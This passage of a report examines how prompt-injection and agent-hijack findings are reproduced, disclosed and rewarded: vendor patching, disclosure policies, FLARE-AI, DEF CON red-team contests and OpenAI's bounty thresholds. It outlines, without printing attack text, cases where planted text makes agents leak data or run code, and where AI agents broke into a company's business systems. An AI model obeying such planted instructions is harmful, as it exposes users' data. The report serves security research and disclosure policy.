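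If an attack gets past the model but a later safeguard stops it from sending anything, the user may lose nothing, and a vendor could reasonably leave the model unchanged. Reproducing the exploit therefore means testing the whole product with its safeguards on and recording where the attack stopped. A demo that shows only the model obeying planted text may not show any harm to a customer.

But the layers have bugs too. Anthropic runs Claude Code inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer, and runs its Claude Cowork agent inside a full virtual machine. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had still missed some risks, including one way for data to get out. The flaws Meged found were in the checks and permissions around the model, and Manifold proposed a one-line change to fix the one it found. Vendors can fix these like any other software bug, so the argument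 that prompt injection is inherent doesn't excuse leaving them in place.

### When the vulnerable version disappears

The vendor of a hosted product often has time to change it in the months between a talk's acceptance and the conference. By the day of the talk, even the vendor may no longer have the vulnerable version.

ZombieAgent ran entirely on OpenAI's servers. TechRadar dates the patch to 16 December 2025. Radware announced the attack on 8 January 2026 and scheduled a live webinar for 20 January, so anyone who tried the attack after the webinar would have been testing a different version of ChatGPT from the one Radware attacked. Customers couldn't investigate past attacks either, because Radware says the attack left no record on their computers and sent no traffic through their company networks. The remaining evidence was whatever Radware had recorded and any logs OpenAI had kept.

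Software on the user's computer leaves more to examine. Manifold compared the relevant code in two releases of Claude for Chrome and found it byte-for-byte identical. The Hacker News downloaded the current release, checked all 90 of its script files, and confirmed both problems, so readers didn't have to rely on either company's word. The attack also worked with three Claude models, so a later test wouldn't depend on Anthropic keeping one model available.

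Many agents run only partly on the user's computer. Comet, for example, is a browser whose chat and agent sessions are hosted on Perplexity's servers, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). A researcher who saves the browser therefore saves only part of the agent. Even when a program is fully local, the vulnerable version can disappear if the vendor forces updates. According to GitLab, Anthropic forced updates for Claude Code releases before 1.0.24 when it fixed a flaw that let the agent read files outside its permitted folder.

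Meged reportedly demonstrated the coding-agent attacks live at Black Hat after the vendors had patched them all, so the demonstration would have needed older software or a rebuilt set-up. Other researchers can start from the CVE entry for the last Claude Code flaw, which lists every version from 0.2.54 up to 2.1.163 as affected. They have less information about the earlier flaws because, according to Underhill, Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned a CVE number.

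Vendors have good reason to retire old versions, because customers who keep using them remain vulnerable. In April 2026 Aonan Guan and colleagues disclosed an attack on automated coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic paid Guan a $100 bounty, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them issued a CVE number or a public advisory, according to a post by Kelly on a software company's blog, which cites press reports. Businesses that had pinned their agents to an older version, as a careful tester would, therefore got no automatic warning that it was vulnerable.

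## What may researchers publish, and when?

When vendors issue no advisory, as with the attack that Guan and colleagues disclosed, customers depend on researchers to tell them about the flaw. The researchers have to decide how much to publish and how long to wait. Custom, bounty terms and the law all affect the decision, and much of the custom dates from when customers installed software themselves.

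### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s many security researchers practised full disclosure, which meant publishing everything about a flaw at once, often with a working exploit. They wanted to put pressure on vendors, as Weld Pond described, but they also pointed out that attackers might already know about a flaw, and administrators would then need the details to protect their systems and check that a fix worked. But with full disclosure, other attackers also learn about the flaw before anyone can install a fix. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping people write several damaging worms.

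Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. But if researchers always wait for the fix, a slow vendor can keep a flaw secret indefinitely, so many researchers set a deadline. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor patches in time, the team waits another 30 days before releasing technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

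Publication seems to make vendors fix flaws sooner. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study which found that disclosure greatly accelerated patch releases. This is better evidence than Weld Pond's recollections, but the study covered ordinary software and predates AI agents.

The extra 30 days make little sense for a hosted agent, because users have nothing to install. Waiting also makes it more likely that the vulnerable version will be gone before anyone else can test it.

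### Why AI flaws fit the rules badly

A disclosure deadline works best when one vendor is responsible for a flaw, can fix it, and agrees that it is a flaw. With AI agents, one or more of these conditions may not hold.

The same weakness often affects several vendors, either because their models respond to similar attacks or because their products run on the same model. A researcher may not know which company's model an application uses (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). AI researchers have asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that involved several developers. The answer was often to fill in several different forms, because there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

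A flaw shared by several vendors also makes it harder to choose a publication date. Suppose ten vendors have the same weakness and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten will fix it in time is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Publishing on day 90 would therefore probably expose the customers of at least one vendor, but waiting for the slowest vendor would mean having no deadline.

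There may also be no complete fix. Suppose a vendor retrains its model and the attack success rate falls from 40% to 4% by day 90. The researcher could reasonably call the flaw fixed or unfixed, and waiting longer might not settle the question. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that model security issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". One could conclude that researchers should publish immediately, because waiting achieves nothing, or that they should never publish the details, because attackers will always be able to use them.

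The best compromise is probably to disclose on the deadline which product is affected, how the planted text gets in and what it can make the agent do, but to hold back the attack text itself. Those details are enough for customers to protect themselves by disconnecting a tool or requiring approval for certain actions.

A vendor may say that the reported behaviour isn't a vulnerability, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in response to Mindgard's report about coding agents that trust a folder permanently. A vendor that considers the behaviour intended and plans no fix has a weak case for asking the finder to keep quiet, though the finder still has to consider the users.

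### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies in which AI vendors tell researchers what to do. They identified 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, in search results and in security.txt files, which list where to report flaws. They found 168 policy documents, some only a contact address with a few lines of text.

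They sorted the contents of these documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. They then divided the passages about AI, which came from 48 vendors, into 422 units for closer coding. Two of the researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them coded the rest. The team also used archived copies to trace 205 policy changes since 2018.

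Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI security explicitly. About 40% ran a bug bounty, another 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact. Model providers did better than average, with 48% mentioning AI issues and 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The researchers grouped the vendors by their stance:

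| Stance | Vendors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Nine vendors that encourage AI reports and explain what they want, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic; 29 that add AI to existing lists; 8, including OpenAI, that send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Vendors that accept security reports but whose own policies don't address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 vendors with no channel and 7 that refuse AI reports |

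"Restrictive" is a misleading label for most of the last group, because only seven vendors explicitly rejected AI reports. A start-up that never set up a reporting address may not have decided to reject them. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them, as Cursor did when it patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

Among the policies that took a position on prompt injection, ten accepted it and four excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, and eight didn't. Google reasoned that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Indirect prompt injection usually harms someone other than the attacker, so it fits more easily into traditional security rules. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. This suggests that researchers should describe an agent hijack's effect,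 such as "reads another customer's files", as well as its technique.

Five vendors cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws. Meta ruled out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Such a rule is understandable for a company sorting through thousands of reports, but it could exclude an attack that works once in 20 attempts and reaches a thousand inboxes. Four of the nine most encouraging vendors made exceptions for excluded flaws if the finder could reproduce them or supply a strong proof of concept.

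Many of the policies offered researchers no guidance on publishing. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 56% had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to promise a response time (65% versus 31%).

These figures describe written policies as of 2025, not how vendors treat the reports they receive. They are probably out of date, since more than 15 companies changed their AI rules in the first eight months of that year, seven of them to address AI vulnerabilities for the first time.

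### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a process for cases that vulnerability rules don't cover. They argued that AI developers should accept reports of bias and unsafe advice as well as security flaws. Under their proposal, a developer publishes an extended model card that states what the model is for and how it should behave. A researcher can then report evidence that the model departs from the card. If the two disagree, an independent panel, rather than the developer, decides whether the behavior counts as a flaw.

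The proposal also includes automated checks of reports and a way to widen the scope over time. Being able to widen the scope partly answers the objection that a developer who writes the card could leave out any behaviour it would rather not fix. Generative Red Team 2, the DEF CON contest with flaw reports and a team of judges, tested this approach. It showed that people could run the process for one model whose developer had agreed to take part. Getting a reluctant vendor to accept a panel's decision is much harder.

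Longpre and colleagues studied the reports themselves, comparing 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter had reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the location, but of these details most forms included only the model's name. Only two of the 12 included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or planned to.

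In the open-source system FLARE-AI, reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear.

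FLARE-AI requires six fields: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or send it to several recipients at once, including AI developers, security agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases. According to the paper, several organisations had committed to receiving reports this way. The paper doesn't yet measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

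A stranger trying to rerun a finding would need more than the required fields:

| Field | Required? | Use in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | Yes | Identifies the product, and the exact version if the reporter gives it |
| Time | Yes | Helps narrow down the version of a hosted product |
| Description | Yes | Explains what went wrong, but may omit the setup |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Tells the stranger what to do |
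| Statistical results | No | Gives a success rate to compare with |
| Evidence files | No | Can include the inputs, outputs and settings |
| Session identifiers | No | Let the vendor find its logs, but don't help anyone else |

Longpre and colleagues kept the required part of a FLARE-AI report short because reporters may give up on a long form. That is sensible for warning a vendor, which has logs and can ask questions, but a valid report may contain nothing that a second research team could run. The paper's list of fields also has no separate entry for an agent's tools and permissions, so a careful reporter would have to add them to the reproduction steps.

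A report can easily fail to identify the exact model version, as the paper's sample report on the theft of part of a language model shows. The sample gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name OpenAI used for several successive releases, but mostly describes two older models. A tester would need the dated release of each model and would still depend on OpenAI keeping those releases available.

### Legal protection for testers

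A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow certain rules won't face legal action for their testing. Vendors usually make this promise in their disclosure policies. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. That is roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five.

Even a good clause binds only the company that wrote it, and usually only while the researcher stays within its rules. Many of the rules are vague. About three-quarters of the policies with a section on legal compliance named no specific law and told researchers to obey all applicable ones.

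In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main US hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It covers research on security flaws, so it's less clear whether it protects tests for bias or harmful output. US copyright law also restricts breaking digital locks, with limited exemptions for security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to add an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. It reasoned that the main obstacles were online platforms' rules, which an exemption wouldn't change.

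The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure processes. This should give researchers somewhere to send a report, but it does not itself give them legal immunity. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safe harbours for good-faith researchers "remain essential" and that difficult liability questions were still open.

Researchers testing a hosted agent may lose access long before any legal threat, because the vendor can suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise to protect good-faith testers from suspension as well as legal action. Protection from suspension also matters for reproducibility, because a second team needs an account to repeat the tests.

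### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security start-up Cathedral read the same norms differently in a dispute over what Cathedral was allowed to do. Cathedral had used AI agents to break into business software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and IT. The AI agents were the attackers, and nobody hijacked Claude, but the dispute would apply equally to an exploit of an AI agent.

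*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral said its agents had reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said Cathedral hadn't reached source code, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude.

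Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty rules, and not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Washington Post* report. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice. It called the findings a wake-up call for American companies.

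The accounts disagree on which rules applied. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral tested under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, while 凤凰网 refers to a bug bounty, which can have a different scope. The vulnerable software belonged to other companies. Anthropic can permit tests of its own systems, but its permission doesn't automatically extend to a supplier's product.

Anthropic's reported complaints concern the testers' conduct during the test and their honesty afterwards, not early publication. Anthropic had closed off the access, and it switched the affected software back on only after the suppliers confirmed their repairs. Bounty rules commonly require researchers to stop once they have proved access. Pay records, meeting notes and internal messages seem like more than that proof required, though Cathedral could argue that a single harmless file wouldn't have shown how far an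 intruder could get. Anthropic would need a full account of the testers' activity to distinguish it from a real attacker's, so leaving things out, if that happened, would be a serious breach.

The headline figure of "under 12 hours" may leave out failed attempts, just as a video of one successful run does. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into its own software before turning to the business tools.

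Both companies have a commercial interest in their own account of events. Tangermann reports that Cathedral sells AI security tools and had federal contracts and a $1.4 billion valuation. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, who reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s invitation, thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Stamos is the security chief at Cognition, whose coding agent competes with Claude Code, but Anthropic confirmed the access, which makes his view hard to dismiss.

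Outsiders can't settle the remaining questions, because neither company has named the vulnerable products or described the flaws, and the suppliers have since fixed the flaws. To judge the dispute over the rules, they would need the terms in force at the time and a complete log of what Cathedral's agents did. The log would help even if only a neutral reviewer could read it.

### Should researchers release the attack?

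A second team can't fully check an attack success rate without the attacks. The two versions of Gray Swan's Shade tool ranked two Claude models in opposite orders, which shows how much a result can depend on the attacks used. But people who want to steal data can also use published attacks, and an exploit against an agent may be a paragraph of English that takes no skill to copy.

Researchers have three main options:

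| Release | Who can check the result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full and immediate | Anyone, while the vulnerable version exists | Attackers can use the material before vendors respond |
| Delayed until a fix or deadline | Anyone, if a vulnerable copy survives | The product may have changed, or may still be vulnerable |
| Restricted to approved people | Those the gatekeeper approves | Outsiders must trust the gatekeeper, and material can leak |

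Publishing an attack in full is easiest to defend when it works only on a saved research system, or when every affected vendor has removed the weakness. It is hardest to defend when the attack works on many live products and has no complete fix. Full publication can also spoil the attack as a test, because vendors can then filter the text or train their models to resist it.

Delayed release works less well for hosted products than for software with version numbers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues faced this problem with *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the work behind FLARE-AI's sample report. They told the affected companies first and published the method after OpenAI and Google had changed their services to counter it. They also withheld one finding, the internal size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Readers could study the mathematics and try the method on open models, but could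 no longer simply repeat the original attack on the original services.

With restricted access, the finder gives the material to the vendor, a government institute or researchers who apply for it. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, also withholds the details of its attacks. If only the vendor has the attack, no one independent can check the vendor's claim that it no longer works. If a committee decides who gets access, it may favour well-known universities over the independent researchers who find many of these flaws. Any collection of unfixed attacks is also a tempting target for thieves, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge for centralised flaw information.

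Secrecy protects users more when the attack was hard to find. If the attack is a minor variation on published work, a competent attacker can write another version, so withholding the text mostly inconveniences other researchers. The case for withholding is stronger for an attack that works on many products, or a tool that generates new attacks automatically.

Researchers can make a finding much easier to check without releasing the attack text. They can publish the product version, the agent's tools and permissions, the harmful goal, the number of attempts and successes, and the verifier. Another team could then try its own attacks under the same conditions. In ACM's terms, the second team could replicate the result but not reproduce it. If its attacks failed, it wouldn't know whether the first result was wrong or its own attacks were weaker.

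Giving the original text to an independent tester would resolve that doubt. The researcher can also publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. If the researcher releases the text a year later, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match shows only that the text existed when the researcher published the hash, so someone still has to run the attack to learn whether it works.

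## Can bounties and contests demand stronger evidence?

Bounty and contest organizers decide what a finder must show before getting paid, so they can ask for evidence that a conference review board doesn't, such as a count of failed attempts. In 2024 the AI Village at DEF CON asked contest entrants for statistics, and in 2026 OpenAI set a minimum success rate for reports of hijacked agents. The hacking contest Pwn2Own instead requires entrants to attack a named product at the event.

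### 2023: one bad answer was enough

The AI Village's Generative Red Team grew out of a demo station at DEF CON in 2022, where visitors tried to break image generators. The first full event, in August 2023, drew 2,244 people to test language models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which players chose challenges from a board and could submit a conversation for points if they got a model to misbehave once in the way the challenge described.

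Even single examples were hard to grade. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes a rehearsal at Howard University where players generated about 10,000 responses in an hour and submitted a few hundred. The organisers needed about one grader for every five players to keep up. They also found that final grades needed more than one opinion, because some submissions required cultural knowledge that a single grader lacked.

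It was also unclear what to count as an attempt. Conversations at the main event averaged 10.29 turns, and the accepted ones averaged 8.68. A player who gets a bad answer on the ninth message could be counted as having made one attempt or nine, which changes the success rate. The recap advises organizers of similar events to limit turns in easier challenges.

When AI Village announced the 2024 event, it explained that it no longer wanted single examples because no data scientist expects a model to be right every time, so a developer can dismiss each bad answer as a fluke. To rule that out, a finder has to supply a representative set of prompts and show that the model tends to fail on them.

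### 2024: a contest for flaw reports

Generative Red Team 2 ran for two days in August 2024 and targeted OLMo, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI that had no tools. A separate model, WildGuard, filtered harmful requests and responses. Participants typed their prompts directly into the chat, so the event did not test agents or indirect prompt injection, but its rules for evidence could apply to both.

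The 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, according to McGregor and colleagues, several of whom judged them. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, played the part of the vendor. They gave participants a three-part rubric:

- **Significance:** is this important?
- **Evidence:** is this supported?
- **Consistency:** does this violate the documentation?

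The documentation was OLMo's model card, which gave some of its claims as percentages. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Participants therefore had a specific number to challenge. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel said it would pay for reports that led to a change in the documentation. It suggested looking for hazardous uses, or for groups of people that existing tests had overlooked, and warned that it wasn't interested in a small collection of jailbreaks.

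Participants could write their tests in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Inspect stores a test's inputs, results and settings in a standard format, which makes reports comparable. Most participants used a simpler web interface from the security start-up Dreadnode, and most of the reports the panel accepted came through it.

The organisers' log of every prompt and output kept participants from reporting only the failures. The panel also spot-checked the data and found several reports whose arguments didn't match it. The log helps less when someone tries 200 prompts, keeps the 20 that work best and measures a success rate on those, because a judge has to search the log for the discarded prompts.

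### Why the bounties changed after one day

After half a day of judging, the panel decided that its payments needed changing, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. It raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 for reports that showed a need to change the model card, and added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt that violated the card. The panel then went back over every report it had received and paid more than 20 of the small bounties.

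Most of those bounties went to jailbreaks. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each, so the panel soon barred them from the lower tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed a general weakness.

The panel reasoned that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs 100 prompts on average to find a failure. At an event with 495 participants, about five would find one with their first prompt. A single failure is therefore almost certain to turn up and is little evidence that the card's 99% figure is wrong.

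In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Dustin Farley, who was new to language models, described how the panel applied this standard. It returned one of Farley's early reports and asked which claim in the model card was wrong, what failure rate the card gave, and what rate Farley had observed. Farley stayed up until 3 a.m. running 20 prompts 25 times each, but the panel still wanted more data.

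Repeats of one prompt mostly show how the model responds to that prompt, so a tester needs many different prompts to estimate how it handles a whole category of requests. Suppose the refusal rate promised on the card is 90% for harmful requests, and the model refuses 14 out of a random sample of 20. The true rate could be as high as 88%, just below the promised rate. If it refuses 70 out of 100, the true rate is probably no higher than 79%.

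AI Safety Institute staff at the event helped Farley learn to run larger tests through code. The panel then accepted a report showing that one way of altering prompts cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to 66–72%. It added those figures to the model card. Farley won two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, a total of $2,350.

McGregor and colleagues describe a "security engineer" who is evidently the same participant, and they think this person would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors pay something for a proof of concept but cap how many they will accept. The total payout was modest for the work involved. McGregor and colleagues put it at $7,400 out of a $10,000 pool, while DEF CON Franklin says the village paid $7,850 to 48 people, and neither explains the difference.

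### What the accepted reports changed

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET. Shea-Blymyer noticed that the model card didn't cover legal advice, and showed that OLMo would readily give it and describe laws that didn't exist. Shea-Blymyer's first version had eight prompts. The panel asked for 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more, and the panel changed the card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice.

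This finding was better supported than a single invented law, but it was new partly because of how the contest was set up. The organisers had deliberately written a card with few details and some claims that no model could meet. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants didn't see.

The remedy also changed only wording, so OLMo would still have produced made-up laws afterward. Warning users has some value, and McGregor and colleagues say later versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit from the reports. But a vendor could respond to a flaw report about an agent by adding a line to its model card saying that the agent sometimes follows planted instructions. The agent would then match its documentation, but the user's email would be no safer.

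Some reports also reflected how the system was set up. While judging, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software told OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, and OLMo didn't always comply. Participants couldn't see this. OLMo is open, so another team could save the model and rerun the reports years later, but it would probably measure fewer failures if it connected the filter more strictly. An agent has many tools and permissions, so there are more such settings to record.

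### The cost of judging 200 reports

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. The panel gave a full review only to reports that passed quick initial checks. It sent most reports back at the initial stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common problem was that the participant had given one example of a well-known failure without showing a pattern.

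Judges worked nonstop through the weekend, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). At half an hour per report, including resubmissions, 200 reports would take 100 hours. The judges also effectively ran a help desk, and volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with them. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked without this personal attention, which an online bounty with thousands of reports could hardly provide.

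Much of the work was deciding whether an answer was harmful. An answer might be dangerous for one user but useful to another, or illegal in one country but normal in another. Shea-Blymyer recalls that the organisers began requiring reports in English because judges struggled with Japanese and Korean. The event's automatic scoring tools "proved more confusing than useful", and participants had no built-in way to label outputs by hand.

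Reports on agents may be easier to judge because a verifier can check whether an agent sent a file to a stranger without debating what counts as offensive. The setup is harder, though, since the verifier needs a mailbox, a file and a copy of the agent with the right permissions.

McGregor and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the load, including a report template, public examples of successful reports, and a reputation system like the one on Bugcrowd, the bounty platform the event used. A reputation system would filter out people who repeatedly send poor reports, but it could also have filtered out Farley, who became the top earner after first sending reports that fell short.

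### The case for statistical proof

Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village, argues in DEF CON Franklin's Almanack that language models will always make mistakes and have exploitable weaknesses, so the realistic aim is to make each break "expensive and short lived". In his view, a report should therefore tell a story and back it with statistical proof that the defences are too easy to break in a situation the model is supposed to handle.

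Cattell also thinks small teams can't write tests that cover every use of a general-purpose model. Bug bounties already help software companies find problems they hadn't thought to look for, and Cattell wants AI developers to use them too and turn outsiders' reports into new tests. Cattell says participants in 2024 wrote better tests for some security topics than the existing ones, though the Almanack includes no comparison.

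The argument against relying on single examples is sound, but a success rate doesn't measure how much effort it took to find the attack. An attack that works 90% of the time may have taken an afternoon to find or, like EchoLeak, about three months. Readers need both the success rate and the effort to judge whether a defence is too easy to break. A complete log could partly measure that effort, because it shows how many prompts each participant tried before the first success.

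Demanding statistical proof also delays reports, and a customer whose agent is leaking files would prefer an early warning. A vendor could accept a single example as a warning, then pay more for the measurements. The panel's $50 and $500 tiers worked roughly like this until jailbreaks overwhelmed the $50 tier.

### A third event about the tests themselves

Cattell announced Generative Red Team 3 in May 2025, and AI Village billed it as a "hack-a-thon for evaluations" at DEF CON that August. The organisers had concluded that findings from the first two events were in formats that vendors couldn't easily use at scale. They had also found a deeper problem in 2024. They had assumed that the tests behind OLMo's model card were accurate, but some were faulty and could make a model look safer than it was.

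According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, participants would get several models, each with a model card based on open-source tests, and would earn bounties by showing that a test was incomplete or contained errors. Suppose a card lists a 95% refusal rate for harmful requests, but the test counts every reply beginning "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A participant could find replies that apologise and then help anyway. Correcting the test would improve every later measurement made with it, whereas a new jailbreak would document only one more failure.

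The event doesn't seem to have taken place, at least in public. In August 2025 its web page had a notice that it would "run online in about a month with partners", and the notice was still there in September 2026. AI Village has published no winners, reports or corrected tests. AI Village says its 2026 programme had two competitions, one for building agents that attack sandboxed targets and one in which models play *Pokémon*. Paying people to find errors in safety tests therefore remains largely untested at DEF CON.

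Other contests have collected statistics without asking entrants to report them. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in a month-long contest against agents built on 22 models. An organiser that runs the platform can count attempts and successes itself, so entrants can concentrate on attacking.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report problems with its models' behaviour through a separate form. It said these problems didn't fit well in a bounty programme because investigating them took substantial research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. On 25 March 2026, the company opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of some of these problems.

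OpenAI's bug bounty programme covers attacks in which someone else's text "reliably" hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time", according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI states no percentage for other harmful actions by an agent, but the finder must show plausible and material harm. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

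The rule makes finders try an attack more than once, which is an improvement on most stage demos. It also helps OpenAI's staff, who have to see the problem before they can fix it. If the original attack worked often, they need fewer retests to check the fix.

But OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a finder must make. As calculated earlier, five successes in ten attempts are consistent with any true rate from about 19% to 81%. The table shows how often an attack would meet the 50% threshold by chance, if the attempts are independent.

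| True success rate | At least 1 of 2 succeed | At least 5 of 10 succeed | At least 50 of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 64% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 98% |

A finder who makes only two attempts can often get an unreliable attack to meet the threshold, and one who repeats the pair of attempts a few times almost certainly can. Someone who honestly tests a 60% attack ten times has a one-in-six chance of missing it. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 50%, a finder would need 9 successes in 10 attempts or 15 in 20.

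OpenAI's rule also selects for a high success rate, which is different from strong evidence. Ten successes in 200 logged attempts would put the true rate between about 2% and 9%, a much more precise estimate than five successes in ten attempts would give. The rule would still exclude the first attack because it works less often.

### Serious flaws below the threshold

Like Meta's rule against problems that can't be reproduced consistently, the threshold can exclude an unreliable attack that reaches many inboxes or does permanent damage.

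Attacks with several steps also tend to fall short. If an attacker has to get an agent to open a document, copy a password from it and send the password out, and each step works 75% of the time, the whole attack works about 42% of the time and misses the threshold, even though each step passes it.

Whether an attack passes also depends on what OpenAI counts as one attempt. An attacker who sends seven emails, each with an independent 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once 52% of the time. A finder could therefore pass by submitting all seven emails as one attack, but would fail by submitting a single email. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which way to count.

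The threshold will probably exclude more reports as agents improve. In the tests described earlier, recent Claude models often resisted more than 95% of attempts, and the few successful attacks were sometimes concentrated in one scenario. A vendor with a well-defended agent has the most to learn from these attacks, but it may hear about very few of them if it pays only for those that work at least half the time.

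The contest at DEF CON used a different standard. Farley's report showed the model failing to refuse 28–34% of malicious requests, and the panel paid for it because the card had listed about 10%. A bounty for agents could likewise state the failure rate the vendor expects and pay for evidence that the true rate is higher. It could also base payment on both harm and success rate, and require a log with a minimum number of attempts. Vendors would have to spend more on checking, and they may be reluctant to publish an expected failure rate for a product they sell.

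OpenAI has also required an attack to work across several cases. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that would get answers to all five of its biological safety questions, starting each time from a new chat. That is harder to achieve by luck than a single bad answer. But applicants had to keep their prompts, responses and findings confidential, so outsiders can't learn much from the results. The target was also temporary, since OpenAI limited the scope to GPT-5.6 after 27 July 2026 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

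### Pwn2Own: attacks on the organisers' terms

The Pwn2Own contest pays researchers to break into products that the organisers name in advance. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty that covers many vendors' products. Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025. At the Berlin contest in May 2026, the 13 AI targets included the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

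Entrants must attack a current version of the product, so the result applies to software people are using that week. An entrant can spend weeks on an exploit that then fails on the latest release. They must also submit a white paper explaining each exploit. The vendors receive the details, and the organisers keep them from the public until the disclosure period ends.

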